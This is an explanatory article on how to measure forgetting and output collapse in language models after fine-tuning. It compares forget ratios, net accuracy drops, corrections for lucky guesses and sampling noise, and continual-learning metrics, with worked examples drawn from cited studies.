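# Measuring forgetting and model collapse after fine-tuning

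## What is measured, and the steps from a response to a score

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and those probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training on a huge and varied body of text. They then adjust them on smaller, selected data, so that the model follows instructions, keeps to a style or copes with a special field such as law. This later adjustment is fine-tuning, and a model may go through it many times. The base model is the model as it stood just before the round of fine-tuning under study, whatever training it had already had. (Some authors keep the term for a model that has had pre-training only.)

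Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Preference optimisation uses pairs or ranked lists of responses and raises the probability of the better ones relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a reward makes those that pass some test more likely. All three methods can change every weight, but many practitioners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer resources. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as freezing the original weights and learning only a correction to chosen weight matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers,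 compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

### Forgetting and collapse

Fine-tuning can do two kinds of damage. One is forgetting, in which the model no longer shows an ability it showed before. For example, *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that Qwen-2-7B solved 46.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, before fine-tuning on a synthetic data set and 39.7% afterwards. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measure forgetting question by question, counting a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly after. They argue that recalling one fact does not make up for losing another.

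To find such losses, evaluators test the model before and after fine-tuning on held-out tasks, which the fine-tuning did not aim to improve. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "held-out" often means unseen items from the task being trained.) The choice of tasks limits which losses they can find. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score on a broad knowledge test rose by 0.4%, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. *CapTrack* therefore defines forgetting more broadly, as any harmful drift in what a model can do, what it will do by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. This definition covers more changes but requires judgement about which are harmful, since a shorter answer or an extra refusal may be an improvement for some users.

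Collapse is damage to the text itself. A degenerate output, such as an endless loop, an empty reply or gibberish, fails as a response whatever its subject. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank responses to driving situations. The trained model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the string "textt" in almost every sample. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a coding model whose multi-line edits shrank to about four tokens during reinforcement learning, while the training job kept running without any error message.

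Forgetting and collapse can both lower test scores. A model that can only write "textt" fails every written test, so it would appear to have forgotten everything if accuracy were the only measure.

### Other meanings of "collapse" and "forget"

Most readers will know "model collapse" in another sense, the decline of models over generations of training on text that earlier models wrote. Xie and Hu (2026) review the research on it in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) simulate it in *Learning by Surprise*. They have a model continue a fixed set of human-written openings, fine-tune it on the results, and have the new model continue the same openings. Probability concentrates on fewer and fewer tokens, which can end in text much like a degenerate output. But they compare a series of models with each other and with human writing, whereas a fine-tuning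 study compares one model before and after fine-tuning.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. In one of their cases, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One research group called this collapse because the error had risen at all, but another took the same figure as evidence against collapse because its definition required the error to grow without limit.

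A third usage refers to loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from versions of the Olmo 3 model. After SFT on worked reasoning, one version scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but kept only 36% of the variety in meaning that its answers had before. Each of those answers may still be good. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* uses "model collapse" for this loss of variety. *LP-SFT* (2026) defines a "collapse rate" for single tokens, which measures how many of the alternatives that had a probability of at least 5% in the base model have dropped below 0.1%.

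Other papers use "collapse" for a change inside the network. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and effective rank estimates how many independent directions those lists use. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as a growing concentration into few directions, which does not mean the loss of all ability. In one of its training sequences, the score on the most recently trained task rose from 54.2 to 70.1 over four stages while effective rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) links falling rank to forgetting, though in small image classifiers. From here on, "collapse" without a qualifier means degenerate text after fine-tuning.

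In machine unlearning, "forgetting" means deliberately removing the influence of chosen data, so a high forgetting score is a success. In the usual terms, set out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), the forget set is the data to remove and the retain set is the rest. The "forget ratio" in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) is the share of the data marked for removal, which the experimenter sets at 5% to 20%. Degenerate text can also count as a success. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) treats incoherent strings as the intended behaviour on forgotten inputs, but *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) argues against reading such output as success. After gradient ascent, which trains a model away from the unwanted text, the model answered everything with "always always always", yet the standard metrics indicated excellent forgetting.

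### The measuring chain

In a before-and-after test on a held-out task, the evaluator gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same items. Each model responds to every item under fixed decoding rules. A pattern-matching rule or another model extracts the final answer, and a grader marks it. The evaluator then pairs the two marks for each item and computes a summary from the pairs.

Faults can enter at every step. A fault that affects both models equally does limited harm to the comparison. Faults that interact with the fine-tuning do more harm, because a change in the length or layout of answers then looks like a change in ability. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed one setting at a time on models with fixed weights. The results indicate how large these faults can be.

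A prompt can skew the comparison if its format suits one model better than the other. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many school and university subjects. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across the five orders. Harmon and colleagues require the same answer format from all their models, and show a few examples to those without instruction training only to teach them that format.

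Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens, and a top-p of 0.95 restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Harmon and colleagues sample at temperature 0.6 with that top-p, so the same model can get an item right in one run and wrong in another. Greedy decoding removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical text. When Verma switched between two software implementations of the same attention calculation, a core operation of these models, Qwen3-8B wrote something different on 52% to 55% of prompts. Repeated runs on one implementation differed on fewer than 1%.

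Truncation can lower a score far more. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 new tokens per answer, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. A limit that is long enough for the base model's answers may cut off those of a fine-tuned model that has learned to write longer explanations, and the evaluator would then mistake truncation for forgetting.

Extraction can pick the wrong piece of text or miss the answer. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of GSM8K responses. Taking the last number in the response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often extracted an intermediate sum.

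A grader then scores the response. If the response is a number or a letter, the grader can simply compare it with the reference answer. For free text, the grader is often a judge, meaning a language model or classifier that grades another model's responses, and judges make mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on science questions with one-letter answers, and the models then replied to questions about dangerous activities with single characters. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe, so the models appeared to have become less safe when they had actually lost the ability to answer.

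An item can't be paired if it lacks a score on one side, for instance because the judge returned nothing usable. If the missing items are mostly hard ones, the remaining pairs overstate the model's performance. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) excludes any run in which more than 3% of answers went unscored.

Finally, the summary can hide changes within the pairs. In *Synthesis by Design*, accuracy on MATH fell by 6.5 percentage points, but more than 6.5% of the problems went from right to wrong, since others went from wrong to right and partly offset the loss. The net drop and the forget ratio measure different things because they treat these two kinds of change differently.

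### Three ways to put the question

Some forms of test skip part of this chain. In multiple-choice scoring by likelihood, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable option as its answer. This takes little compute, and because the model writes nothing, there is no answer to extract. However, the probabilities must come from the position in the text where the answer belongs. Verma tested one Qwen3-14B model on one sample of MMLU questions and obtained scores between 75.2% and 77.2% from three sound set-ups, one of them a likelihood method. A fourth set-up used the probability of the answer letter at the first position after a chat-style prompt, where the letter did not reliably appear. It gave a score of 21.1%, about what guessing among four options would yield. A similar mismatch lowered Mistral-7B's score by only 1.6 points, so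 there is no standard correction.

Likelihood scoring also cannot detect collapse. Li and colleagues' Llama-2 model ranked responses almost perfectly by probability but could not write a sentence.

Multiple-choice questions can be scored by letting the model write a reply and then identifying the option it chose. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate language model to identify the option and instructs it not to solve the question itself. This extractor can return an option, "no answer" or "multiple answers", and the study reports the share of valid answers alongside accuracy. A fall in that share is an early hint that fine-tuning has changed the form of the replies.

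In open generation, the model has to write its own answer, whereas a multiple-choice test lets it rank or check answers it is given. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that models score lower on open generation. This form of test is the closest to ordinary use and depends most on the grader. Scores from different forms are not interchangeable, so if a model were tested by likelihood before fine-tuning and by written answer after it, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the change of test.

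### Five possible outcomes

A free-form response can be something other than "right" or "wrong". Suppose a prompt asks for the largest planet in the solar system and tells the model to finish with a line that starts with "Answer:". The invented replies below show five outcomes.

| Outcome | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Correct | Jupiter outweighs all the other planets together. Answer: Jupiter |
| Wrong | With its rings, Saturn is the biggest. Answer: Saturn |
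| Refused | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request. |
| Unparsed | That would be Jupiter, by a wide margin. |
| Degenerate | The largest the largest the largest the largest the largest |

The unparsed reply is right about Jupiter and breaks only the format, but many scoring programs still mark it wrong. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, counts a failed extraction as an error. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, puts replies with an invalid format, several candidate answers or no answer before the token limit in a separate category from failures of the ability under test. Studies also differ in how they treat refusals. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, which measures harmful attitudes in fine-tuned models, excludes refusals from its rate and counts a reply as misaligned only if a judge also scores its coherence above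 50 out of 100.

How a study scores replies without a gradable answer can decide whether it finds forgetting at all. For example, a base model might get 80 of 100 held-out questions right and 20 wrong. After fine-tuning, it gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and the other 25 replies are 5 refusals, 15 that can't be parsed and 5 that are degenerate. Accuracy falls from 80% to 60% if everything except a correct answer counts as wrong, but stays at 80% if only the 75 gradable replies count. Either figure can mislead on its own, because the 60% treats a missing answer line as missing knowledge, while the 80% may leave out the questions that the model can no longer handle. Reporting all five counts lets readers see how refusals, unparsed replies and degenerate output contributed to the drop.

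Some replies fit two categories. A refusal normally lacks the answer line as well, and a model may give the correct answer and then repeat it until it reaches the token limit. An evaluator therefore needs to apply the same order of checks to both models, for example degenerate text first, then refusal, then extraction and grading. Unparsed and degenerate replies are especially hard to tell apart when models call software tools, because a call has to follow an exact syntax. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces the collapse of small Qwen models to fragments of control tokens, the special markers that open and close a tool call, which leaked into ordinary sentences. It attributes the failure mainly to this broken structure rather than to a decline in the models' underlying ability, two causes that an accuracy score alone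 would not distinguish.

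## Forget ratios and other ways to count what was lost

Once an evaluator has marked the same items before and after fine-tuning, each item falls into one of four cells: right both times, right only before, right only after, or wrong both times. The accuracy-based measures of a single fine-tune all come from the counts in these cells, but differ in which counts they add up and what they divide by.

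| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | K (kept) | L (losses) | K + L |
| Wrong before | G (gains) | W (wrong both times) | G + W |
| Total | K + G | L + W | N |

Accuracy before fine-tuning is (K + L) / N, and accuracy after it is (K + G) / N. The net drop is the first minus the second, which is (L − G) / N because the kept items cancel. Computing it requires only the two accuracies, and it is negative when gains outnumber losses.

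Two other measures count only losses. The first, L / N, divides losses by all items. The forget ratio, L / (K + L), divides them by the items the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Any of those items without a correct answer afterwards counts as a loss, so the ratio also depends on how the evaluator treats refused and unparsed replies.

The relative drop is one minus the ratio of accuracy after fine-tuning to accuracy before it, or (L − G) / (K + L). It equals the forget ratio when there are no gains and is smaller otherwise.

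### A worked example

Three published figures are enough to fill in the table for Qwen-2-7B on the MATH test. *Synthesis by Design* reports that accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.7% and that about 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the model solved 2,310 before fine-tuning and 1,985 after. About 455 problems were losses and about 1,855 were kept. The other 130 or so solved after fine-tuning were gains, and about 2,560 were wrong both times.

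The net drop is therefore 6.5 percentage points, which is the 9.1% lost minus the 2.6% gained. The relative drop is 14.1%, and the forget ratio is 455 out of 2,310, or about 20%. All five figures come from the same two sets of answers. *Synthesis by Design* uses "forgetting rate" for the 9.1% figure, which is less than half the forget ratio.

The researchers built their training data from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K, so the fall on MATH happened on a task that the fine-tuning aimed to improve. Accuracy on GSM8K did improve, from 67.55% to 78.01%, but 2.5% of the problems still went from right to wrong, which is a forget ratio of 3.7%.

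The researchers took the fact that the 9.1% exceeded the 6.5-point drop as support for their view that the model had mainly forgotten knowledge. But the comparison can't support that view, because L is never smaller than L − G. The result would have been the same if every loss had been a lucky guess the first time or a cut-off answer the second. Their other evidence is one problem that both versions of the model answered. The original wrote a longer reply that drew on background knowledge, and the fine-tuned version kept to the immediate problem. They suggest that fine-tuning suppresses the retrieval of knowledge, which is different from erasing it. Harmon and colleagues likewise caution that their own score may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge that the model still has.

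### Why count item by item

Accuracy can stay nearly the same after fine-tuning even when many individual answers change. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 models fine-tuned for reasoning with their base models, using greedy decoding. One of them, S1.1-3B, scored 64.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and its base model had scored 65.0%. The scores differ by only one problem, but 51 problems had gone from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, so the forget ratio was 15.7%. A large improvement can come with losses too. OpenR1-Qwen-7B raised its score on OlympiadBench, another mathematics test, from 42.5% to 56.6%, but got wrong more than a fifth of the problems its base model had solved.

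The accuracies before and after fine-tuning only set limits on the losses. The share of test items lost is at least the net drop in accuracy and at most the smaller of the accuracy before and the error rate after. For S1.1-3B, that share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 35.2%, which gives a forget ratio between 0.3% and 54%. In the MATH example, the forget ratio could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Calculating the actual figure requires per-item results, which published tables rarely include.

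Harmon and colleagues argue for item-level counting because pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable. Average accuracy suits a test such as recognising cats in photographs, where each picture is another sample of the same task. In a test of knowledge, however, learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another, and remembering how the NumPy software library handles arrays doesn't help a programmer who needs the syntax of a particular cloud service. In their results, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, brought substantial gains in mathematics, while losses were greatest in questions about culture and general knowledge. An average over all categories would offset those losses with the gains.

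The argument has less force for skills. If a model starts failing one long division problem after fine-tuning but starts solving another of equal difficulty, its skill at division has probably not changed, so the net drop is a good measure. Item-level counts also include every answer that flips by chance, whereas chance flips in opposite directions tend to cancel in the net drop. But people who rely on a model may still care about individual items, because a request that used to work can fail even when the model's overall skill is steady.

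That concern motivated an older measure from software updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) studied what happens when a newer image classifier replaces an older one. Its negative flip rate is the share of all test items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, or L / N. This rate is useful for choosing between two releases because it shows the operator how much of the total workload will newly fail. The forget ratio is useful for measuring how much of an earlier ability survived.

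The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The table below shows results on three tests for S1.1-1.5B, the smallest S1.1 model that Li, Xu and colleagues evaluated. The last column is computed from their results.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Losses over all items | Forget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 46.2% | 37.6% | 19.2% | 42% |
| OlympiadBench | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.1% | 59% |
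| GPQA Diamond | 23.2% | 16.2% | 17.7% | 76% |

MATH-500 has the highest share of losses over all items but the lowest forget ratio, because the base model had more correct answers there to lose. The share of losses over all items cannot exceed the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so a weak model will always appear to forget little by that measure. For this reason, Harmon and colleagues report the maximum possible forgetting next to their score. Their introduction describes the score as a fraction of the items the model knew before fine-tuning, but their formula divides by all items.

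The forget ratio has the opposite weakness. It can depend on very few items, or on items the model got right by guessing. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, and the base model's 23.2% is about what guessing would give, so the 76% is poor evidence of lost knowledge. In *Synthesis by Design*, Mistral-7B solved only 4.5% of MATH before fine-tuning, partly because it followed instructions poorly, so a forget ratio for that model would depend on about 225 of the 5,000 problems. Reporting K, L, G and W avoids having to choose one measure, because readers can compute any of them from those counts.

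### Drops across groups and benchmarks

Much published work on forgetting measures net drops, which can also be calculated for groups of items. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2 7B on one task, then on a second, and defined forgetting as the fall in accuracy on the first. In one pair, the first task was to judge whether statements about 13 demographic groups were toxic, and the second was to answer yes-or-no questions testing common sense. Accuracy on the toxicity task fell by 38 points to 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. When the order was reversed, accuracy on the common-sense questions fell by 9 points.

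They also subtract the overall drop from each group's drop and call the difference "biased forgetting". It was largest for statements about Muslims, at 10 points, which makes the drop for that group about 48 points. Separating the groups reveals some of what an average hides without requiring marks for each item, but losses and gains still cancel within each group.

Averaging over several benchmarks raises the same problem one level up. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, measures forgetting on five benchmarks covering instructions, knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. It sets any improvement to zero before averaging:

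forgetting = average over the benchmarks of max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

If one benchmark fell by 5 points, another rose by 5 and the other three stayed level, the plain average change would be zero, but this measure would give 1 point because it counts gains as zero. This keeps a gain in code from hiding a loss in mathematics. But it also counts random dips and ignores random rises, so even an unchanged model would show some forgetting. *InstructReplay* also reports the largest single decline, which is useful when a developer can't accept serious damage to any one ability.

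Relative drops appear under other names. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected errors in small language models by fine-tuning on them one at a time. They then measured the share of responses that exactly matched the reference answer on 3,600 examples, 100 from each of 36 tasks the models had originally trained on. Their "exact-match drop ratio" is the change in this score divided by the score before fine-tuning. As printed, the formula gives a negative number for a fall, but their tables show falls as positive.

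The ratio was 9.3% after a series of corrections to the BART0 model, and 1.6% when the training also repeated old examples that a separate predictor had marked as likely to be forgotten. Some corrections to the FLAN-T5 model gave ratios slightly below zero. A negative value means that gains outnumbered losses, though some examples may still have been lost. Jin and Ren also define the forget ratio, which is the share of initially correct examples that turn wrong after a correction.

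### What right-or-wrong marks leave out

All these measures start by marking each item right or wrong, which ignores how close a wrong answer was. In *The Gentle Collapse*, Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give the example of two image classifiers that both misidentify a picture. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and a wrong class 0.49. The other gives the correct class 0.05. Both count as the same error when accuracy is calculated, though the first classifier nearly chose the correct class. In experiments with 100 image classes, the researchers found 31 cases in which accuracy for a class was zero. In the median case, the correct class still ranked above about 65% of the others.

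An evaluator can do something similar with a language model when scoring multiple-choice questions by likelihood. Free-form questions have no short list of options.

Another approach compares the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's answers instead of the correct ones. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) used it because a fine-tuned model may make different errors from its base model, and accuracy doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another. This comparison measures any drift from the base model, including improvements, so it can't establish damage on its own.

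For refusals of harmful requests, however, it directly gives a forget ratio. Neither of the two fine-tuned models in that study refused any request that the base model had accepted, so there were no gains. Of the requests that the base model refused, one model had stopped refusing 25% and the other 50%.

### Sequences of tasks

Measuring forgetting in a model that learns several tasks in a row requires more than one baseline score. Researchers in continual learning, the study of such sequences, start from a table of accuracies. In the notation of Anwar and colleagues, a(k, j) is the accuracy on task *j* after training on task *k*. The invented example below has three tasks.

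| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80% | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 84% | 70% | – |
| After training on task 3 | 72% | 66% | 75% |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it. With T tasks, the formula is:

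backward transfer = average over tasks j < T of [a(T, j) − a(j, j)]

In the example, task 1 went from 80% to 72% and task 2 from 70% to 66%, so backward transfer is −6 points. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value means later training helped with earlier tasks.

Chaudhry and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the fall from the best earlier score instead:

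forgetting = average over tasks j < T of [the highest a(k, j) for k < T, minus a(T, j)]

The score on task 1 reached 84% after training on task 2, so it has dropped 12 points by this measure. The score on task 2 has dropped 4, and the average drop is 8. The best past score is the better reference if the developer could go back to any earlier version of the model. But the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so this measure tends to grow with the number of tests. Backward transfer uses one fixed reference for each task and is easier to interpret when judging whether later training did harm overall.

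After a single fine-tune there is only one earlier score, so both measures equal the net drop, with the sign reversed for backward transfer. A held-out task outside the training sequence has no a(j, j), so the base model's accuracy has to take its place.

"Backward transfer" now has a second meaning. Harmon and colleagues use it for gains alone (G / N), so it can be positive even when the model got worse overall. In the MATH example, it would be +2.6% by their definition and −6.5 points by the original one.

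### Training trajectories

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing each checkpoint shows when the model stops answering an item correctly and whether it recovers. Li, Xu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and tested eight checkpoints of each. Many answers switched between right and wrong several times. Their "Temporal Forgetting Score" is the share of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the last one did not. For Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, 58.7% of OlympiadBench questions were solved by at least one checkpoint but only 39.7% by the last, which gives a score of 19.0%.

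The score is useful for deciding which checkpoint to keep, or whether to combine answers from several. It is a poor measure of damage to a base model because it includes questions that the base model never solved and that the model could solve only briefly during training. It also tends to rise with the number of checkpoints, since each one is another chance to be right by luck.

The abstract of *Temporal Sampling* describes its forgetting scores as shares of final errors, but the paper's definition and results divide by all questions. The lowest score, 6.4%, came from a model that ended with 79.8% accuracy on MATH-500. That model got 20.2% of the questions wrong, so the forgotten questions make up about 32% of its final errors.

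*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) records whether image classifiers get each training example right after every pass through the data, then fits a decay constant to each example's record. Unlike the before-and-after measures, a decay constant is a rate in the ordinary sense, a speed of loss over time. The paper credits Toneva and colleagues with finding earlier that networks trained from scratch never forget many of the examples they have learned.

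To summarise a whole trajectory in one number, researchers can use the area under the forgetting curve. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, computes it from perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and is lower for better predictions. The calculation takes the logarithm of perplexity on an earlier task, subtracts its value just after the model learned that task, and sets negative results to zero. It then averages this gap over the training steps since tracking began:

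area under the forgetting curve at step t = 1 / (t − t₀) × the integral from t₀ to t of max(0, log perplexity at step s − log perplexity just after learning the task) ds

Khadangi trained several models on web text, then Wikipedia articles, then arithmetic problems. At the end, a standard model with 144 million weights had a value of 1.15, and one version of the new design had a value of 0.44. The scale is logarithmic, so perplexity rose to about 3.2 times its earlier level on average for the standard model and about 1.6 times for the new design.

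A final score can miss a drop that later reverses. Anwar and colleagues cite research by De Lange and others that found a sharp, temporary drop just after a new task begins, which tests at the end of each task miss. The area under the curve includes that drop if the tests are frequent enough. The drop matters if a model stays in use while it learns, but a developer who releases only the finished model has more use for the final score.

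Areas for different metrics may have different units. For two of the other metrics, Khadangi divides the forgetting by the model's earlier gain on the task if that figure is available, and otherwise uses the raw gap.

### One name, several denominators

"Forgetting rate" can mean a share of test items or a speed. *FOREVER* (2026) uses it to mean the average rise in prediction error on earlier tasks per training step. (Machine-learning researchers call this error "loss", which doesn't refer to lost items.) For a small Qwen3 model, the rate was 0.0023 over the first 60 steps on new tasks, 0.0018 over the next 60 and 0.0010 over the 60 after that, so forgetting continued but slowed. "Forget ratio" is also ambiguous because it has a separate meaning in machine unlearning.

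| Work | Name of the measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthesis by Design* | Forgetting rate | Losses | All items |
| Harmon and colleagues | Forgetting, before correction for guessing | Losses | All items |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Lost Score | Losses | All items |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Temporal Forgetting Score | Items right at some checkpoint and wrong at the last | All items |
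| Ung and colleagues | Forgetting | Losses minus gains | All items |
| Jin and Ren | Exact-match drop ratio | Losses minus gains | Items right before |
| *FOREVER* | Forgetting rate | Rise in prediction error | Training steps |

Dividing any of the first three measures by the accuracy before fine-tuning turns it into a forget ratio. Readers can convert the two measures that subtract gains from losses only if the study also reports the gains.

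## Losses that arise by chance: guessing, sampling and training seeds

A model can answer a test item correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterward without having forgotten anything. It may have guessed the first time, or it may solve the problem only on some attempts. Fine-tuning is also partly random, because a seed (the number that starts a computer's random draws) sets details such as the order of the training examples. Each of these sources needs its own check, since correcting for one does little about the others.

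### Lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues correct their loss counts for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks at random among its k options. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, and on this assumption every wrong answer is a failed guess. The share of items that the model got right by luck is therefore:

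lucky share = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

On a four-option test with 80% accuracy, the 20% of wrong answers imply that another 6.7% were lucky, so the model knew 73.3%. The model can't forget more than it knew, which gives a ceiling:

maximum forgetting = (k × accuracy before − 1) / (k − 1), or zero if this is negative

A loss by pure chance requires a lucky guess before fine-tuning and a wrong answer after it. Harmon and colleagues multiply the two shares:

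chance losses = lucky share before × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this from the observed losses over all items and set negative results to zero. The correction for gains is always the same size, so the net drop does not change unless one of the results is set to zero.

The correction works well for a model that guesses throughout. For S1.1-1.5B on GPQA Diamond, the formula estimates chance losses at 21.5%, more than the 17.7% of items the model lost, so the adjusted loss is zero. The ceiling is also zero because the base model scored below chance.

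Harmon and colleagues illustrate their formula with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. They put raw forgetting at 10% and adjusted forgetting at "about 6%". The 6% figure appears in both the first version of their paper, from October 2025, and the later conference version. The formula gives 8%, because it subtracts 2 points (6.7% times the 30% of answers that are wrong afterwards). The raw figure of 10% also holds only if no items went from wrong to right, but the same assumptions predict that about 2% would do so through lucky guesses.

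That slip affects only the illustration. A larger problem is that the formula can remove too little. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and makes new random guesses on the other half each time, and that fine-tuning changes nothing. Its accuracy is 62.5% before and after, of which 12.5 points are luck. In the unknown half, a quarter of the first guesses are right, and three-quarters of those items are answered wrongly the second time. The model therefore shows losses on 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 9.4% of all items. The formula removes 12.5% × 37.5% = 4.7 points and leaves the other 4.7 points counted as forgetting.

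The guesses in this example are independent of each other, as Harmon and colleagues require. But an unchanged model guesses on the same half of the items both times. All the lucky guesses are in that half, where the error rate is 75%, while the formula uses the whole test's error rate of 37.5%. The table gives the result for unchanged models with different amounts of knowledge.

| Answers the model knows | Accuracy | Chance losses | Amount the formula removes | Remainder |
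|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 81.3% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The correction is exact only for a model that guesses every answer. For an unchanged model that guesses as assumed, the correct amount to subtract is (1 − accuracy) / k. With four options, the remaining error is at most 4.7 points. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it is under 10% and moderate between 10% and 20%, so this error could move a result from one band to the next.

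Models that repeat their guesses cause the opposite error. A model may favour option C whenever it is unsure, or find the same wrong option plausible every time. If it makes the same guesses before and after fine-tuning, no losses arise by chance, yet the formula still subtracts an estimate of them. Suppose the half-ignorant model repeats all its guesses and truly forgets 4% of the test. It guesses on the forgotten items and gets a quarter of them right, so only 3% of items show up as losses. The formula subtracts 5.1 points, and the reported forgetting is zero.

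In their later version, Harmon and colleagues compare the formula with a stricter count. They run every test with at least three sampling seeds and keep only the items on which two runs agree before fine-tuning and two runs agree after it. Forgetting is then the share of these stable items that went from right to wrong. The two measures correlate strongly across their benchmarks, which supports using the formula to rank models and subjects. The correlation is weaker evidence that the formula gets the amount of forgetting right, because a formula that removed too little chance loss everywhere would still correlate with the stricter count. The model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest afresh on each run would show 2.5% forgetting by the stricter count, 4.7% by the formula and 9.4% with no correction.

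### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

When a question has no answer options, there is no k and the correction can't be computed, but losses can still arise by chance if the model samples its answers. Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability p, and fine-tuning doesn't change p. The item counts as a loss if the model answers it correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterward, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The probability of a gain is the same. Both are largest at p = 0.5, where a quarter of such items become losses and another quarter become gains.

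Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 400 that the model gets right with probability 0.5, 400 that it always gets right and 200 that it never does. An unchanged model would score about 60% both times, but about 100 items, or 10% of the test, would go from right to wrong. Its forget ratio would be 17%. Running the comparison several times and averaging the loss rates, as Harmon and colleagues advise in the later version of their paper, makes the 10% more stable but doesn't bring it closer to zero, because every comparison has the same expected number of chance losses.

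Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared well over 100,000 pairs of models question by question. A model's probabilities of answering each item correctly fit a curve on which most items lie near 0 or 1 and fewer lie in between. If that curve holds, two runs of one model with average accuracy p disagree on a share p(1 − p) of the items, and half of those disagreements are losses. An unchanged model would then have a forget ratio of (1 − p) / 2, which is 25% at an accuracy of 50% and 10% at an accuracy of 80%.

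These figures are rough guides for models that sample at ordinary temperatures. Wang notes that the curve fits poorly when a model is nearly guessing on a multiple-choice test. On one test of code reasoning, repeated answers varied much less at temperature 0.2 than at 0.8. The figures still help in judging published loss counts. *Synthesis by Design* attributes Qwen-2-7B's 9.1% losses on MATH to forgotten knowledge, but for a model with 46.2% accuracy, Wang's curve gives chance losses of about 12% if the model samples its answers. Greedy decoding would lower that figure, and a second run of the base model would show by how much.

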